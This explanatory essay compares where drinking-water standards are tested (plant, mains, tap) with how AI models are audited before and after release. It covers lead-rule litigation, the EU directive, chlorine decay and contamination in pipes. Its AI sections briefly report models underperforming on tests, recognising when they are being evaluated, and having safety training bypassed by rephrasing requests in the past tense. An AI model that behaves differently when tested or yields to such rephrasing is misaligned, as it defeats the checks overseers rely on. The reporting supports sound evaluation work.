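# Testing at the Source and Testing at the Point of Use: Drinking Water Standards and AI Audits

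## Two places to check: the source and the point of use

Drinking water standards are legal limits and required procedures that protect people who drink from a public supply. AI audits are independent checks of a company's claims about the safety and behaviour of its AI systems. In both fields, an inspector can test a product at its source, where one organisation controls it and one test covers everyone downstream, or at the point of use, where people drink the water or type into the chatbot. The results can differ. Water that meets every limit at the treatment plant can pick up lead in the pipes of an old house, and an AI model that passes its tests before release can behave differently inside a product with real users.

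### From the river to the tap

City tap water often starts in a river. The utility draws it through an intake into a treatment plant, where operators add coagulants (chemicals that make fine suspended dirt stick together), stir gently so that the clumps grow, let the clumps settle, and filter the water. They also add a disinfectant, commonly chlorine, to kill or disable microbes. The result is finished water, which *Definitions* in the eCFR (the US government's online text of federal rules) defines as water that enters the pipe network for people to drink without further treatment, apart from upkeep such as a booster dose of disinfectant. It leaves the plant at the entry point, and the distribution system (the mains, pumps, storage tanks and service lines) carries it to buildings.

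The National Research Council's *Drinking Water Distribution Systems* (2006), written by an expert committee that advised the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes that route in detail. Transmission mains, often two feet or more across, carry water over long distances, such as from the plant to a storage tank. Distribution mains, usually 4 to 12 inches across, follow the streets. A service line, usually an inch wide or less, connects the main to each building's premise plumbing, the pipes and fittings inside the building that end at the tap. Narrow pipes matter because each gallon of water in them touches more wall. In a full round pipe, the wall area per unit of water is 4 divided by the diameter, so a gallon in a one-inch pipe touches 24 times as much wall as a gallon in a 24-inch main. Premise plumbing also makes up most of the length of the US network, which is almost 1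 million miles without it and more than 6 million with it.

Water can take a long time to reach the tap, largely because engineers size the mains and tanks for firefighting. A household draws 2 to 20 gallons a minute, while firefighters at a single burning house need 750 to 1,500. Nearly three quarters of a typical system's capacity is for firefighting, so on ordinary days water moves through it slowly. The committee reported that in parts of the Las Vegas system, water stayed in the network for more than a week.

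Most utilities are responsible for the water only as far as the curb stop, a shut-off valve near the edge of the property. The building owner is responsible for the rest of the service line and all of the premise plumbing, up to the tap.

### From training data to a user

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes the stages from raw data to daily use. Developers first collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower sets of examples and by rewarding the outputs they want and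 penalising those they don't. They alternate this training with tests until the results satisfy them. Tests of the model's abilities or behaviour before release are called pre-deployment evaluations. They might consist of exam questions, programming tasks, or attempts to coax the model into giving dangerous help.

Most users never use a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish OpenAI's model GPT-5 from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Developers may also add filters that block harmful requests and answers, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps. Another company, the deployer, may then build its own product on top, such as a customer service chatbot with its own instructions and records. Deployment includes both real people's use of the model and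 everything that surrounds it. It also changes over time, because developers keep fine-tuning their models after release and connect them to databases of recent facts.

### Process checks, tests and audits

A safety claim about water or an AI model can rest on how the product was made, on a measurement of the finished product, or on an outsider's review of either. People often treat these as the same kind of evidence, but they support quite different conclusions.

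Disinfection is a clear example of a process check. To show that treatment has dealt with the parasite *Giardia*, a utility measures the treatment itself rather than counting parasites in the finished water. Its staff multiply the concentration of disinfectant, in milligrams per litre, by the contact time in minutes, then divide the product by the figure that federal tables list for 99.9 percent inactivation under the same conditions. If the table gives 100, a plant that holds 1 milligram per litre for 60 minutes scores 0.6 and falls short. At 100 minutes it scores 1.0, and regulators then assume that the treatment has inactivated 99.9 percent of the parasites.

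The equivalent check for AI covers the data that went into a model, what the developer filtered out, and which outputs the training rewarded. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for example about biological threats. Somebody who confirms that the filter ran has checked the process without asking the model any questions. But inferring the result from the process is much less reliable for AI than for chlorine. Training has no equivalent of the tables that show how many parasites a given amount of disinfectant inactivates, and developers cannot always predict what behaviours a new model will develop.

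Testing the product makes that inference unnecessary. A chemist measures lead in a bottle of finished water, or an evaluator gives the finished model a series of tasks and grades its answers.

The World Health Organization's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* (2022) describe two ways of supervising a water supplier. Under the audit approach, the supplier does most of the testing, and the auditor, a third party, may never handle the water. The auditor examines the records, confirms that the testing programme is running, and makes both announced and unannounced visits. Under direct assessment, the supervising agency collects and tests samples itself.

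Writers on AI use "audit" more broadly than WHO does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures properties of models, systems or the organisations that run them. The audits it proposes for the most capable ("frontier") systems include both, with access to confidential information, so they cover what WHO splits into auditing and direct assessment. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) extends the term further, to continuous statistical monitoring of systems already in use. The jobs it lists include examining training pipelines and datasets, assessing evaluation protocols, and probing a deployed system from outside. A company that describes its model as "audited" could mean any of these, so a buyer should ask which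 kind of audit was done.

When an auditor reviews a test that the developer has already run, the audit is a check on a check. Water regulation has a simple example. Under the eCFR definitions, a laboratory can demonstrate its competence on a performance evaluation sample, a reference sample whose true concentration the laboratory does not know. A correct result shows that the laboratory can measure a sample correctly, but gives no information about the water in any particular town.

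An audit of a real result has the same limit. It can remove doubts about the result, but it can't extend the result to things the test didn't measure. Suppose a competent laboratory finds no lead in a sample from the entry point, and an auditor confirms the handling of the bottle, the instrument and the arithmetic. The audit makes it more certain that the water had no detectable lead at the entry point, but it provides no information about a lead service line two miles away. Or suppose a developer reports that its model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests. An auditor can confirm the count, the grading and the version of the model, but the finding still covers only those 1,000 requests.

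Auditors can also object that the 1,000 requests were too easy, and Brundage and colleagues want them to be free to define their own metrics rather than validate the ones a company has picked. But if an auditor then runs a harder test, the new knowledge comes from that test.

### Two official statements of the gap

The compliance point is the place where a utility or regulator takes the sample used to decide whether water meets a standard. If a product meets the standard there but fails it in use, there is a compliance gap. Official bodies have described such a gap in both drinking water and AI.

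The National Research Council committee wrote in 2006 that most regulatory mandates for drinking water concentrate on enforcing standards at the treatment plant, not within the distribution system. The committee found that physical, chemical and biological reactions can substantially change treated water on its way to the consumer. Some federal rules already applied downstream, including limits on disinfection by-products in the network and lead monitoring at the tap, but utilities did not monitor for most contaminants that can degrade water in the pipes.

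The committee's main evidence from public health was the record of disease outbreaks. Reported outbreaks had fallen since about 1980, including those that began in distribution systems, but the share that began in distribution systems had grown. This is roughly what one would expect if better treatment had fixed the problems at the plant but done less about those in the pipes. The committee cautioned that the share may have grown because investigators looked harder at the pipes once fewer outbreaks came from poor treatment. The record therefore supports the claim that a good plant is not sufficient, but it is weaker evidence of how large the remaining risk was. The committee's statement is also twenty years old, and EPA has rewritten some of the rules since.

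The AI statement dates from February 2026 and comes from Bengio and colleagues, who were advised by a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They found that a model's results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. They call this the "evaluation gap" and trace it to three weaknesses.

Many tests do not measure what they are meant to measure. A model can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions, or may have already seen the questions in its training data. In experiments, models have also performed worse on tests than elsewhere. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

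Even a sound benchmark score may not predict how a model performs in real use. In one study the report cites, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so rerunning the benchmark would have revealed little of the problem. Another study found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from high-scoring models across more than 300,000 real medical interactions, but it did not establish that such answers are common.

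Nobody can anticipate every way a model might fail. For example, researchers got past safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

These two gaps differ. The water committee objected to the location of the test, because the measurement at the plant may be accurate but the water can change afterward. The AI complaint also covers changes after testing, but it is broader, because a test can mislead even about a model that nobody has altered. Testing closer to the user would help with changes that happen after testing, but it would not by itself fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

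### Matching the parts

With that difference in mind, the two chains line up roughly as follows.

| Drinking water | AI |
|---|---|
| River or well water | Training data |
| Treatment at the plant | Pre-training and post-training |
| Disinfectant concentration × contact time | Check of data filters and training rewards |
| Sample at the entry point | Pre-deployment evaluation |
| Mains, storage tanks and service lines | Filters, tools and updates that the developer adds |
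| Premise plumbing | The deployer's own instructions, data and software |
| Water from the tap | Answers and actions in a user's hands |

The match is an analogy, so each row needs evidence from both fields, and some differences are already clear. Lead is measured in the same unit everywhere (the US action level, the concentration that can oblige a water system to act, is 0.010 milligrams per litre), so a chemist can measure it at the plant and at the tap and subtract one figure from the other. A benchmark score and a rate of harm among users are different quantities and can't be subtracted. A plant also makes new water every minute, so yesterday's sample describes water that has already gone, whereas a model's weights stay the same until somebody changes them. In this respect, a test at the source should hold up better for AI than for water.

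There are still good reasons to test at the source. One plant serves many taps, just as one model underlies many products. Brundage and colleagues deliberately place their audits upstream because an improvement there benefits everything other companies build on the model. They also argue that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited. They exclude companies that only deploy other people's models, which puts the boundary in much the same place as the curb stop, but they expect separate assessments of how systems act in particular high-risk settings.

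Sampling at the tap is not enough on its own either. The current edition of the WHO's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* warns against relying only on tests of the end product, even frequent ones, to establish microbial safety. Contamination can come and go quickly, and many people may have drunk the water by the time a laboratory detects it.

Both official statements imply that passing a test at the source does not guarantee quality at the point of use. It is harder to say which product a pass applies to, under which conditions, and for how long.

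## Choosing where a water standard applies

Before 1974, regulators in the United States checked drinking water almost only at the treatment plant. Federal rules now put some compliance points at the entry point to the distribution system, some within the system and some at the tap, depending largely on where a contaminant gets into the water.

### Before and after the 1974 Act

The first federal rule on drinking water quality dates from 1912, when passengers on interstate trains drank from a shared cup. For the next half century, federal standards covered only interstate carriers such as railways. By the 1960s every state had its own rules, which were often inconsistent with one another. According to the National Research Council, most utilities in those years concentrated on meeting standards at the treatment plant, although it was known that water could deteriorate in the pipes.

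There was good reason to trust treatment plants. In Pittsburgh, treatment helped bring typhoid deaths down from 158 per 100,000 people in the 1880s to 5 per 100,000 in 1935. But around 1951 the yearly number of waterborne outbreaks nationwide stopped falling, and may have risen slightly afterwards. This was one reason Congress passed the Safe Drinking Water Act in 1974.

EPA, which had to write the national standards, interpreted the Act as requiring utilities to meet some of them at various points within the distribution system, not at the plant's outlet. Utilities therefore had to account for their mains and tanks to comply. But EPA's early rules applied the limit on turbidity, or cloudiness, where water entered the distribution system.

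The Act also exempts any water system that only stores and distributes water, gets all of it from a regulated system with a different owner, sells none of it, and does not carry passengers between states. An office building that pipes city water to its own staff can qualify, regardless of how many people drink the water.

### The legal limit and the place of sampling

For most contaminants, the federal standard is an enforceable limit called the maximum contaminant level. The U.S. Code's *§300f. Definitions* describes it as the highest level of a contaminant allowed in water "delivered to any user of a public water system".

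The phrase "any user" suggests that the standard applies where water reaches the customer, but the definition doesn't mention a treatment plant, meter or tap. Separate rules tell the utility where to sample, which for most regulated chemicals, including arsenic and many pesticides, is the entry point to the distribution system. This is reasonable as long as the chemical comes from the river or well and the pipes add none, because one sample can then represent the water at thousands of taps.

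Where water quality clearly changes after the water leaves the plant, the rules set the compliance point downstream. Coliform bacteria, which utilities use as a warning sign of contamination, can enter or grow in the network. The disinfectant residual, the chlorine or chloramine still in the water, fades as the water travels. Disinfection byproducts, which form when a disinfectant reacts with organic matter, can keep forming after the water leaves the plant.

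| Compliance point | What the utility samples there | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Most regulated chemicals, such as arsenic and many pesticides | They come mainly from the source water or the treatment |
| Distribution system | Coliform bacteria, disinfectant residual, disinfection byproducts | They appear, fade or build up in the pipes |
| Tap | Lead and copper | They come mainly from service lines and premise plumbing |

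The compliance point can vary even within one group of substances. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2022) set ceilings on disinfectants as well as contaminants, since too much chlorine is also a hazard. They define a disinfectant ceiling as a level that water should not exceed "at the consumer's tap", but utilities test for compliance upstream of the tap. For chlorine and chloramine, utilities sample water in the distribution system, and for chlorine dioxide, they take daily samples at the entrance to that system.

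Because compliance is based on averages, a utility can meet a standard while some of the water it delivers exceeds the limit. For chlorine and chloramine, the running annual average of the utility's monthly averages must stay at or below the limit. For disinfection byproducts, the utility averages the results at each monitoring location over four quarters. Suppose one location gives 60, 70, 90 and 80 micrograms per litre of trihalomethanes, a common group of byproducts with a limit of 80. The average is 75, so the location passes, although people nearby drank water above the limit for part of the year. That may be acceptable for a substance that does its harm over decades, but it means that the words "any user" in the statute do not guarantee that every glass of water meets the limit.

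The regulations also account for problems in a building's own plumbing. They define a "domestic or other non-distribution system plumbing problem" as coliform contamination confined to the single service connection where the utility took the sample. A sample meant to check the utility's network can therefore detect a fault in a customer's pipes. This complicates testing for bacteria. It is the normal case for lead, which led to a lawsuit over whether a numerical limit made sense.

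### A limit at the meter or a limit at the tap

Lead once had an ordinary numerical limit, a maximum contaminant level of 50 micrograms per litre that EPA set in 1975. In 1988 EPA proposed a numerical limit for lead in source water, measured at the entry point, and a separate treatment requirement for lead that dissolves from pipes. Testing against the source-water limit would have found very little lead, because fewer than one percent of public systems drew source water containing any.

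EPA's final 1991 rule dropped the numeric limit and instead required a treatment process, known as a treatment technique. All large systems had to install corrosion control, which adjusts the water's chemistry so that it dissolves less metal from the pipes. Smaller systems had to do so only if tap sampling showed lead above an action level, then 15 micrograms per litre and now 10. *Addressing Lead in Drinking Water*, from the Congressional Research Service, calls the rule unlike most drinking water regulations for this reason.

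The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, went to court. The Act lets EPA choose a treatment technique only when it is not "economically or technologically feasible" to determine a contaminant's level. The group argued that because laboratories can measure lead cheaply, EPA had to set a maximum contaminant level and apply it at the tap, where the user receives the water.

A federal appeals court rejected this. In *American Water Works Ass'n v. EPA*, Judge Ginsburg (1994) explained that Congress expected a maximum contaminant level to measure both the quality of the drinking water and the utility's efforts to reduce the contaminant. No single sampling point measures both for lead. A reading at the meter, where water enters the customer's premises, shows how well the utility has controlled lead but not how much people drink, since the customer's plumbing may add more. A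 reading at the tap shows how much lead people drink but in effect holds the utility responsible for its customers' plumbing.

Two neighbours on the same main might each receive water with 1 microgram of lead per litre at the meter. The first has newer plumbing, and her tap water contains 2 micrograms per litre, while the second has old lead solder in his pipes, and his contains 18. If a limit of 10 applies at the meter, both houses pass, even though the second family drinks water well above the limit. If the same limit applies at the tap, the utility fails at the second house, although it delivered identical water to both.

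The example also shows a weakness in the court's account. The amount of lead the solder releases depends partly on how corrosive the water is, which the utility can change. Corrosive water may contain almost no lead at the meter and pick up plenty in the next ten metres. A meter reading would therefore leave out part of the utility's own contribution, making it a poorer measure of effort than the court supposed. Corrosion control addresses that contribution, a point in EPA's favour that is easy to overlook when contrasting the meter with the tap.

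AI has a similar problem. A finished product can fail a test because of the deployer's instructions or data, but how badly a model behaves under poor instructions depends partly on how its developer trained it. The test result therefore does not fully separate the developer's contribution from the deployer's.

### Why the court accepted a treatment technique

The legal dispute was over the word "feasible", which the Natural Resources Defense Council took to mean physically possible at a reasonable cost. EPA conceded that measuring lead was feasible in that sense, but it read the word as "capable of being accomplished in a manner consistent with the Act". It was concerned that a utility facing a hard limit on lead at the tap might treat its water so aggressively against corrosion that levels of other regulated contaminants rose.

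The court found that the ordinary meaning of "feasible" could defeat the purpose of the Act, and it accepted EPA's reading as reasonable. It also agreed that a single national limit was poorly suited to lead, because plumbing varies from city to city and utilities generally did not control the sources of the lead. With a corrosion plan designed for each system, utilities could find the best overall treatment, one that reduced lead without pushing another contaminant over its limit. Federal rules similarly define "optimal corrosion control treatment" as treatment that brings lead and copper at users' taps as low as a system can without violating any other national drinking water standard.

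The two kinds of standard differ in what follows a bad result. A utility that exceeds a maximum contaminant level is in violation, but one that exceeds the lead action level remains in compliance as long as it takes the required steps. Under the 1991 rule, it first had to install corrosion control or improve what it had. If lead stayed high, it then had to replace 7 percent of its lead service lines each year. EPA based the action level on what it thought corrosion control could achieve at the time, not on health effects.

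The court held that the Act did not require a numerical limit for lead at the tap, but it did not hold that the Act forbade one. It also relied on a doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. Earlier rulings that depended on it still stand, but a court considering the question anew would have to determine the best reading of "feasible" itself.

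### The later case for a number at the tap

EPA kept the treatment technique when it revised the lead rule in 2021, and several environmental and civil rights groups sued. In *Initial Opening Brief of Petitioners*, their lawyers, Novak, Lieberman-Klein and colleagues (2022), argued that the facts behind the 1994 decision had changed. They were arguing one side's case, but they answered the court's reasoning point by point, and some of their answers are good.

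In 1991, most lead in drinking water came from household plumbing, whose fixtures could contain up to 8 percent lead. Congress has since tightened the rules for new plumbing, and a 2011 law cut the permitted lead content to 0.25 percent. EPA now says the greatest contributor is lead service lines, the pipes that join houses to the water main. The lawyers cited estimates that between six and ten million American homes had one. They argued that if most of the lead comes from these lines, EPA can no longer excuse utilities on the ground that the problem lies in their customers' plumbing.

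The change in the main source weakens the court's premise but does not overturn it, so it helps the challengers less than they suggest. The 1994 opinion listed privately owned service lines, along with faucets and solder, among the sources that utilities did not own. A homeowner may still own the part of the line on private land, and control of that part is still disputed. The limits on new fixtures also did not remove the old ones.

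The challengers have a stronger argument on side effects. In 1991, EPA feared that a numerical limit would force utilities into bad trade-offs. Congress later amended the Act to let EPA set a higher maximum contaminant level than it otherwise would if a stricter one would cause a harmful rise in other contaminants. The agency can therefore choose a number that avoids those trade-offs. One national number still might not suit every city's water, but the amendment shows that Congress has considered the problem.

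Novak and colleagues also pointed out that EPA already made utilities deal with pipes they did not own. Under the 2021 rule, utilities had to list customers' lead service lines and give priority to homes with lead lines when sampling. A replacement counted towards a utility's quota only if it covered the whole line, including the private part. The lawyers asked why a utility that could be responsible for a private pipe under a treatment technique could not also be responsible for one under a numerical limit.

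One possible answer is that the two kinds of responsibility differ. A utility can plan, pay for and finish replacing a pipe, but keeping the water at every tap below a limit also depends on what the owner has installed indoors and how long the water has stood there. The inconsistency the lawyers found is real for service lines, but much weaker for the plumbing beyond them.

EPA's remaining reason was that lead readings fluctuate, depending on how long the water has stood, whether the pipes have been disturbed and how the sample is taken. The lawyers replied that EPA's own scheme depended on those readings, since a high result triggers the required work. They added that EPA had set numerical limits for trihalomethanes, whose levels also vary, depending on season, temperature, acidity and time in the pipes. Canada recommends a maximum of 5 micrograms of lead per litre. Quebec's legal limit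 is 5 micrograms, and Ontario's is 10.

The Canadian examples show that a numerical limit for lead can work as law. The comparison with trihalomethanes is less convincing, because those form from a disinfectant that the utility itself added. An unreliable reading can be good enough to start an investigation but not to prove a violation. That would justify some caution about the limit, though perhaps not EPA's refusal to set one.

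The case for a numerical limit is stronger given what the alternative permitted. For systems with high lead, the 2021 rule cut the required pace of replacement from 7 percent of lines a year to 3 percent, which extended the time to replace them all from a little over 14 years to about 33. A household whose line was replaced last could drink water with high lead for that whole period while its utility met every requirement.

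### The European choice

The European Union put its limit at the tap well before that lawsuit, in *Council Directive 98/83/EC* (1998), and current law keeps it there. Article 6 of *Directive (EU) 2020/2184* (2020) requires water from a distribution network to meet the limits where it comes out of the indoor taps that people normally drink from. This applies to chemicals and microbes as well as lead.

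That looks like the arrangement the American court thought unfair to utilities. The directive avoids the unfairness by separating where water is tested from who is responsible for a failure. Its obligations fall on national governments, not directly on suppliers. If a government can show that a failure is due to the "domestic distribution system" or its maintenance, the directive treats it as having met its obligations, subject to separate duties for hospitals, schools and other large buildings that many people use. The domestic system means the pipes, fittings and appliances between the network and the taps, but only where national law does not make the supplier responsible for them. The owner could therefore be responsible for a pipe in one country when the supplier would be responsible for the same pipe in another.

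Even after tracing the fault to the owner's plumbing, the government must ensure that someone acts to reduce any risk that the water will fail to meet the limits, for instance by advising the owner on repairs. The supplier may have to treat the water differently before it reaches the building. The people who drink the water must also receive a warning and advice.

In the house with the old solder and 18 micrograms of lead, a limit at the tap has a clear advantage over a limit at the meter, because the reading counts as a failure and the family should hear about it. But if the solder is to blame, nobody upstream has broken the law, and the family may go on drinking the water until the owner pays for a plumber.

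The directive limits lead to 10 micrograms per litre, falling to 5 by January 2036. Lead pipes persist in older buildings, and governments do not always have the power to make owners replace them, so the directive calls the lower limit "aspirational" for obligations concerning domestic plumbing. New materials, however, have to meet the lower limit at the tap.

A compliance point at the tap doesn't mean that every sample must be taken there. Annex II of the European Union directive lets a country sample within the supply zone or at the treatment works if it can show that the measured value would not get worse on the way to the tap. But inspectors must take samples for lead, copper and nickel at the consumer's tap, without running the water first. For many stable chemicals, European and American utilities may end up sampling in the same place. The European rule requires evidence that the value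 won't get worse before anyone samples upstream of the tap, whereas the American rules build that assumption into their list of sampling points.

### Managing every step

All these arrangements detect a problem only once it appears in a sample. The World Health Organization's guidelines recommend adding a water safety plan, in which the supplier identifies what could go wrong at each step from the catchment (the land that drains into the source) to the consumer. The plan's three main parts are an assessment of the system, routine monitoring of the measures that control each danger, and written procedures for normal operation and emergencies.

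In this method, a hazard is something in the water that can hurt people, such as a bacterium, and a hazardous event is whatever lets the hazard in or fails to remove it. Suppose birds can enter a storage tank through a torn screen on its air vent. The bacteria in their droppings are the hazard, and the torn screen is the hazardous event. The control measure is an intact screen. For monitoring, someone checks the screen every week. If they find a hole, they follow a written procedure to isolate and disinfect the tank. None of this needs a laboratory, and it can prevent contamination that a monthly sample would find late or miss.

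The 2020 directive writes this approach into law and divides the water's route into three stretches, each with its own assessment. Governments must ensure that catchments are first assessed by July 2027. Suppliers must assess their own systems, from the intake through treatment, storage and pipes, by January 2029. A separate assessment of domestic plumbing is due by the same date. Each assessment must be reviewed at least every six years. Suppliers must also confirm that their disinfection works and check the materials that touch the water. Governments may exempt some of the smallest suppliers from assessing their systems if those suppliers keep up regular monitoring.

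The assessment's findings can change what a supplier tests for. If a substance can only come from a treatment that the supplier does not use, the authorities may let it stop testing for that substance. If the assessment finds a new danger, the supplier must expand its testing. This directs money to where the risk is, but a mistake in the assessment can end the test that would have exposed it. Perhaps for that reason, the directive keeps a list of core parameters that no supplier may drop, and it applies its limits at the tap.

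The plan is less thorough inside buildings. Legionella, a bacterium that grows in warm plumbing and infects people who breathe in droplets, causes more ill health in the European Union than any other waterborne microbe. Testing every building for it would cost too much, so the directive requires a general analysis of the risks in domestic plumbing, and monitoring where that analysis finds specific dangers. Countries may focus this monitoring, for both Legionella and lead, on large public premises such as hospitals and schools. The general analysis does not cover individual properties. For an ordinary house, governments need only consider encouraging the owner to assess the risks.

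## Tracing what changes between the plant and the tap

Treated water keeps changing after it leaves the plant. Its chlorine level drops, bacteria grow on the pipe walls, metals dissolve into it, and dirty water can leak in from outside. Testers can sometimes predict these problems from a clean sample taken at the entry point, but more often the cause is in a pipe, tank or building that the sampled water has not yet reached.

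### Water age

Water age is the time water has spent in the distribution system since leaving the plant. *Effects of Water Age on Distribution System Water Quality* (2002), which the American Water Works Association prepared for EPA, cites a survey of more than 800 US utilities with an average water age of 1.3 days and a maximum of 3.0 days. Individual systems vary more widely. A North Carolina utility traced fluoride through its mains and found ages from 2 to 75 hours. In a Canadian system serving 24,000 people, a computer model estimated that water at dead ends was 300 to 600 hours old, or up to 25 days.

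Sizing mains for firefighting adds a great deal to water age, because a pipe's volume grows with the square of its diameter. A mile of 8-inch main holds 13,786 gallons, four times as much as a mile of 4-inch main, so water takes four times as long to get through it if the households along the street use the same amount. Common engineering standards call for neighbourhood mains of at least six inches, although much smaller ones would carry enough for drinking and washing. The effect is greatest in small systems. In the largest mains of a big city, ordinary demand is already so high that fire protection hardly affects the size.

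Engineers also size pipes for the demand they expect 20 years ahead, so a half-built suburb may have old water until more people move in. Mistakes can also let water age in the pipes. EPA's *Protecting Water Quality Through Water Age Management* describes a southern utility, serving 2.2 million people, that had four weeks of positive coliform tests and low disinfectant. Staff eventually found 44 valves that had been closed for maintenance and never reopened.

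A sample at the entry point can't show any of this, since the water there has an age of zero.

### How chlorine fades

The simplest model of chlorine loss assumes that a fixed fraction of what remains disappears in each short interval:

dC/dt = −kC, which gives C = C₀·e^(−kt)

Here C₀ is the concentration at the entry point, t is the water age in days, and k is the decay rate per day. With k = 0.5, water that leaves the plant with 1.0 milligram of chlorine per litre has 0.52 left after 1.3 days, 0.22 after 3 days and 0.007 after 10 days. The half-life is 0.693 divided by k, or about 1.4 days. Doubling the dose at the plant therefore adds only 1.4 days of protection, and it also makes the chlorine more likely to form byproducts.

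No single k fits every town. Part of the decay happens in the water itself, where chlorine reacts with natural organic matter and dissolved iron. Engineers can measure this part by filling several bottles at the plant and testing one every few hours. The rest happens at the pipe wall, where rust and bacteria use up chlorine. If chlorine reaches the wall easily, the two parts add up roughly as follows:

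k = k_b + 4k_w/D

The first term is decay in the water. In the second, k_w measures how readily the wall consumes chlorine and D is the pipe's diameter. Suppose chlorine decays at a rate of 0.4 per day in the water and another 0.1 per day at the wall of a 12-inch main. In a one-inch pipe of the same material, the wall rate would be 1.2 per day. That would raise the total from 0.5 to 1.6 per day and cut the half-life from 1.4 days to about 10 hours.

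The simple exponential model is only an approximation. In corroded iron pipes, chlorine can react with the wall so fast that its loss depends mainly on how quickly the flow carries it there. Several studies reviewed by the National Research Council found that chlorine disappeared faster in such pipes when the water moved faster. Chloramine also breaks down on its own, at a rate closer to proportional to the square of its concentration. Even so, researchers found the simple exponential adequate for San Francisco's water, which contains little organic matter.

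EPA's *Maintaining a Disinfectant Residual* describes a system serving 6,000 people where free chlorine had fallen below 0.1 milligrams per litre at the edges. In the worked example above, chlorine would take 4.6 days to fall that low. Automatic flushing of the worst spots raised it above 0.2. A larger utility in the eastern United States found that flushing one problem area worked from September to June but not in July and August, when water use there was lowest. The utility also had to replace the cast iron pipes.

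A plant laboratory can measure the starting chlorine concentration and, with the bottle test, the decay in the water, but not how much chlorine the pipe walls will consume or how long the water will stay in the pipes. Its measurements alone are therefore not enough to predict the chlorine at a given tap.

### What forms and grows in the mains

Some of the lost chlorine ends up in byproducts such as trihalomethanes and haloacetic acids. Among utilities that used river or lake water and kept chlorine in their networks, trihalomethanes rose by about 50 percent on average as the water passed through the system. At that rate, water with 60 micrograms per litre at the entry point would reach 90, which is above the limit of 80.

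Haloacetic acids usually rise less than trihalomethanes, and they sometimes fall, likely in part because bacteria consume some of them once the chlorine is gone. A falling level can therefore be a sign that the water has lost its chlorine. The site with the most trihalomethanes also may not have the most haloacetic acids.

An ordinary sample taken at the plant misses the later rise. A laboratory could forecast much of it by keeping a bottle of chlorinated water for as long as the oldest water stays in the pipes, then testing it. The forecast would still omit reactions with deposits on the pipe walls.

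Chloramine forms trihalomethanes more slowly, which is one reason utilities switch to it, but it can lead to nitrification, in which bacteria convert ammonia to nitrite and then nitrate. Chloramine is a compound of chlorine and ammonia, and as it decays it releases ammonia that feeds these bacteria. As they use up the ammonia, the remaining chloramine becomes less stable, so it decays faster and releases more. The bacteria also grow more freely with less disinfectant in the water. The cycle tends to start in large tanks and slow stretches of pipe.

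Nitrification typically adds less than 1 milligram of nitrogen per litre, while the limit for nitrate is 10. Losing the disinfectant is the greater danger. In water with little natural buffering, nitrification can also lower the pH enough to dissolve lead or copper. Utilities test for nitrate and nitrite at the entry point, before nitrification begins. In a 2003 survey, only 11 of the 34 states that replied required or encouraged utilities to control nitrification.

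Other bacteria attach to pipe walls and form a thin living layer called biofilm. Virtually every distribution system has it, however pure the water. According to the National Academies' *Medium Priority Issues*, most of the bacteria floating in the mains have broken off from biofilm. These bacteria rarely harm healthy people, but biofilm can shelter *Legionella* and relatives of the tuberculosis bacterium, especially in buildings.

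Coliform bacteria can live in biofilm too, which makes them less useful as a warning sign. A positive test may reflect only harmless growth on the pipes, and that growth can mask bacteria from a real leak.

The plant can estimate how much food it sends to the biofilm by measuring the organic carbon that bacteria can easily use. Dutch researchers found that water was stable without disinfectant when this carbon was below about 10 micrograms per litre, and American researchers have suggested limits of 50 to 100 for water that contains disinfectant. But some pipe materials also leach substances that feed bacteria. The main US standard for materials in contact with drinking water limited toxic contaminants but included no test for bacterial growth when the National Research Council committee reviewed it.

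### What pipes add

All pipe materials leach something into water, usually too little to matter beyond an odd taste. Lead is by far the most important exception. Some PVC pipes made before about 1977 release vinyl chloride, which causes cancer, at levels above the federal limit. In unusual cases, cement materials have released enough aluminium to kill dialysis patients.

Corrosion also leaves a layer of rust and minerals, called scale, on the inside of metal pipes. A thin, smooth scale protects the pipe and the water, but scale can also collect contaminants. Researchers have found that arsenic builds up on iron deposits even when the water contains less than 10 micrograms per litre, the current US limit. If the water's chemistry later changes, the deposits may release the arsenic.

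Arsenic stored in scale could therefore reach the tap even if every sample passed at the entry point, where US utilities test for it. The committee called for more research on the problem, so the mechanism is better established than its frequency.

A plant can test how corrosive its water is, but how much metal the water dissolves also depends on the pipes it will touch.

### Ways in from outside

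Water mains are under pressure, so a cracked pipe normally leaks outward. The pressure can drop suddenly when a pump loses power, a main breaks or firefighters open a hydrant. If it falls below the pressure of the groundwater around the pipe, groundwater can flow in through the crack, along with anything that has leaked from a nearby sewer.

Low pressure and frequent outages contributed to a typhoid epidemic in Dushanbe, Tajikistan, in 1997, with 8,901 cases and 95 deaths. In 2002, six people at a New York trailer park became seriously ill with *Giardia* after a power cut created negative pressure. But the National Academies found too little data to judge whether brief drops in pressure are a substantial source of risk. Dushanbe's supply problems were chronic, so its epidemic is a poor guide to the effects of a momentary drop in a network that usually maintains pressure.

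Contaminants can also enter through a cross-connection, a physical link between drinking water and a source that is unsafe to drink. At a Wisconsin high school in 1995, the plumbing sucked water from a flooded football field into the building through hoses lying on the field, and 148 people caught norovirus. At a Florida middle school in 2001, a maintenance worker used drinking water to dilute antifreeze in the air conditioning chiller. The chiller was at higher pressure than the drinking water, so the mixture flowed back into the supply, turned the water in the bathrooms pink and made three students ill.

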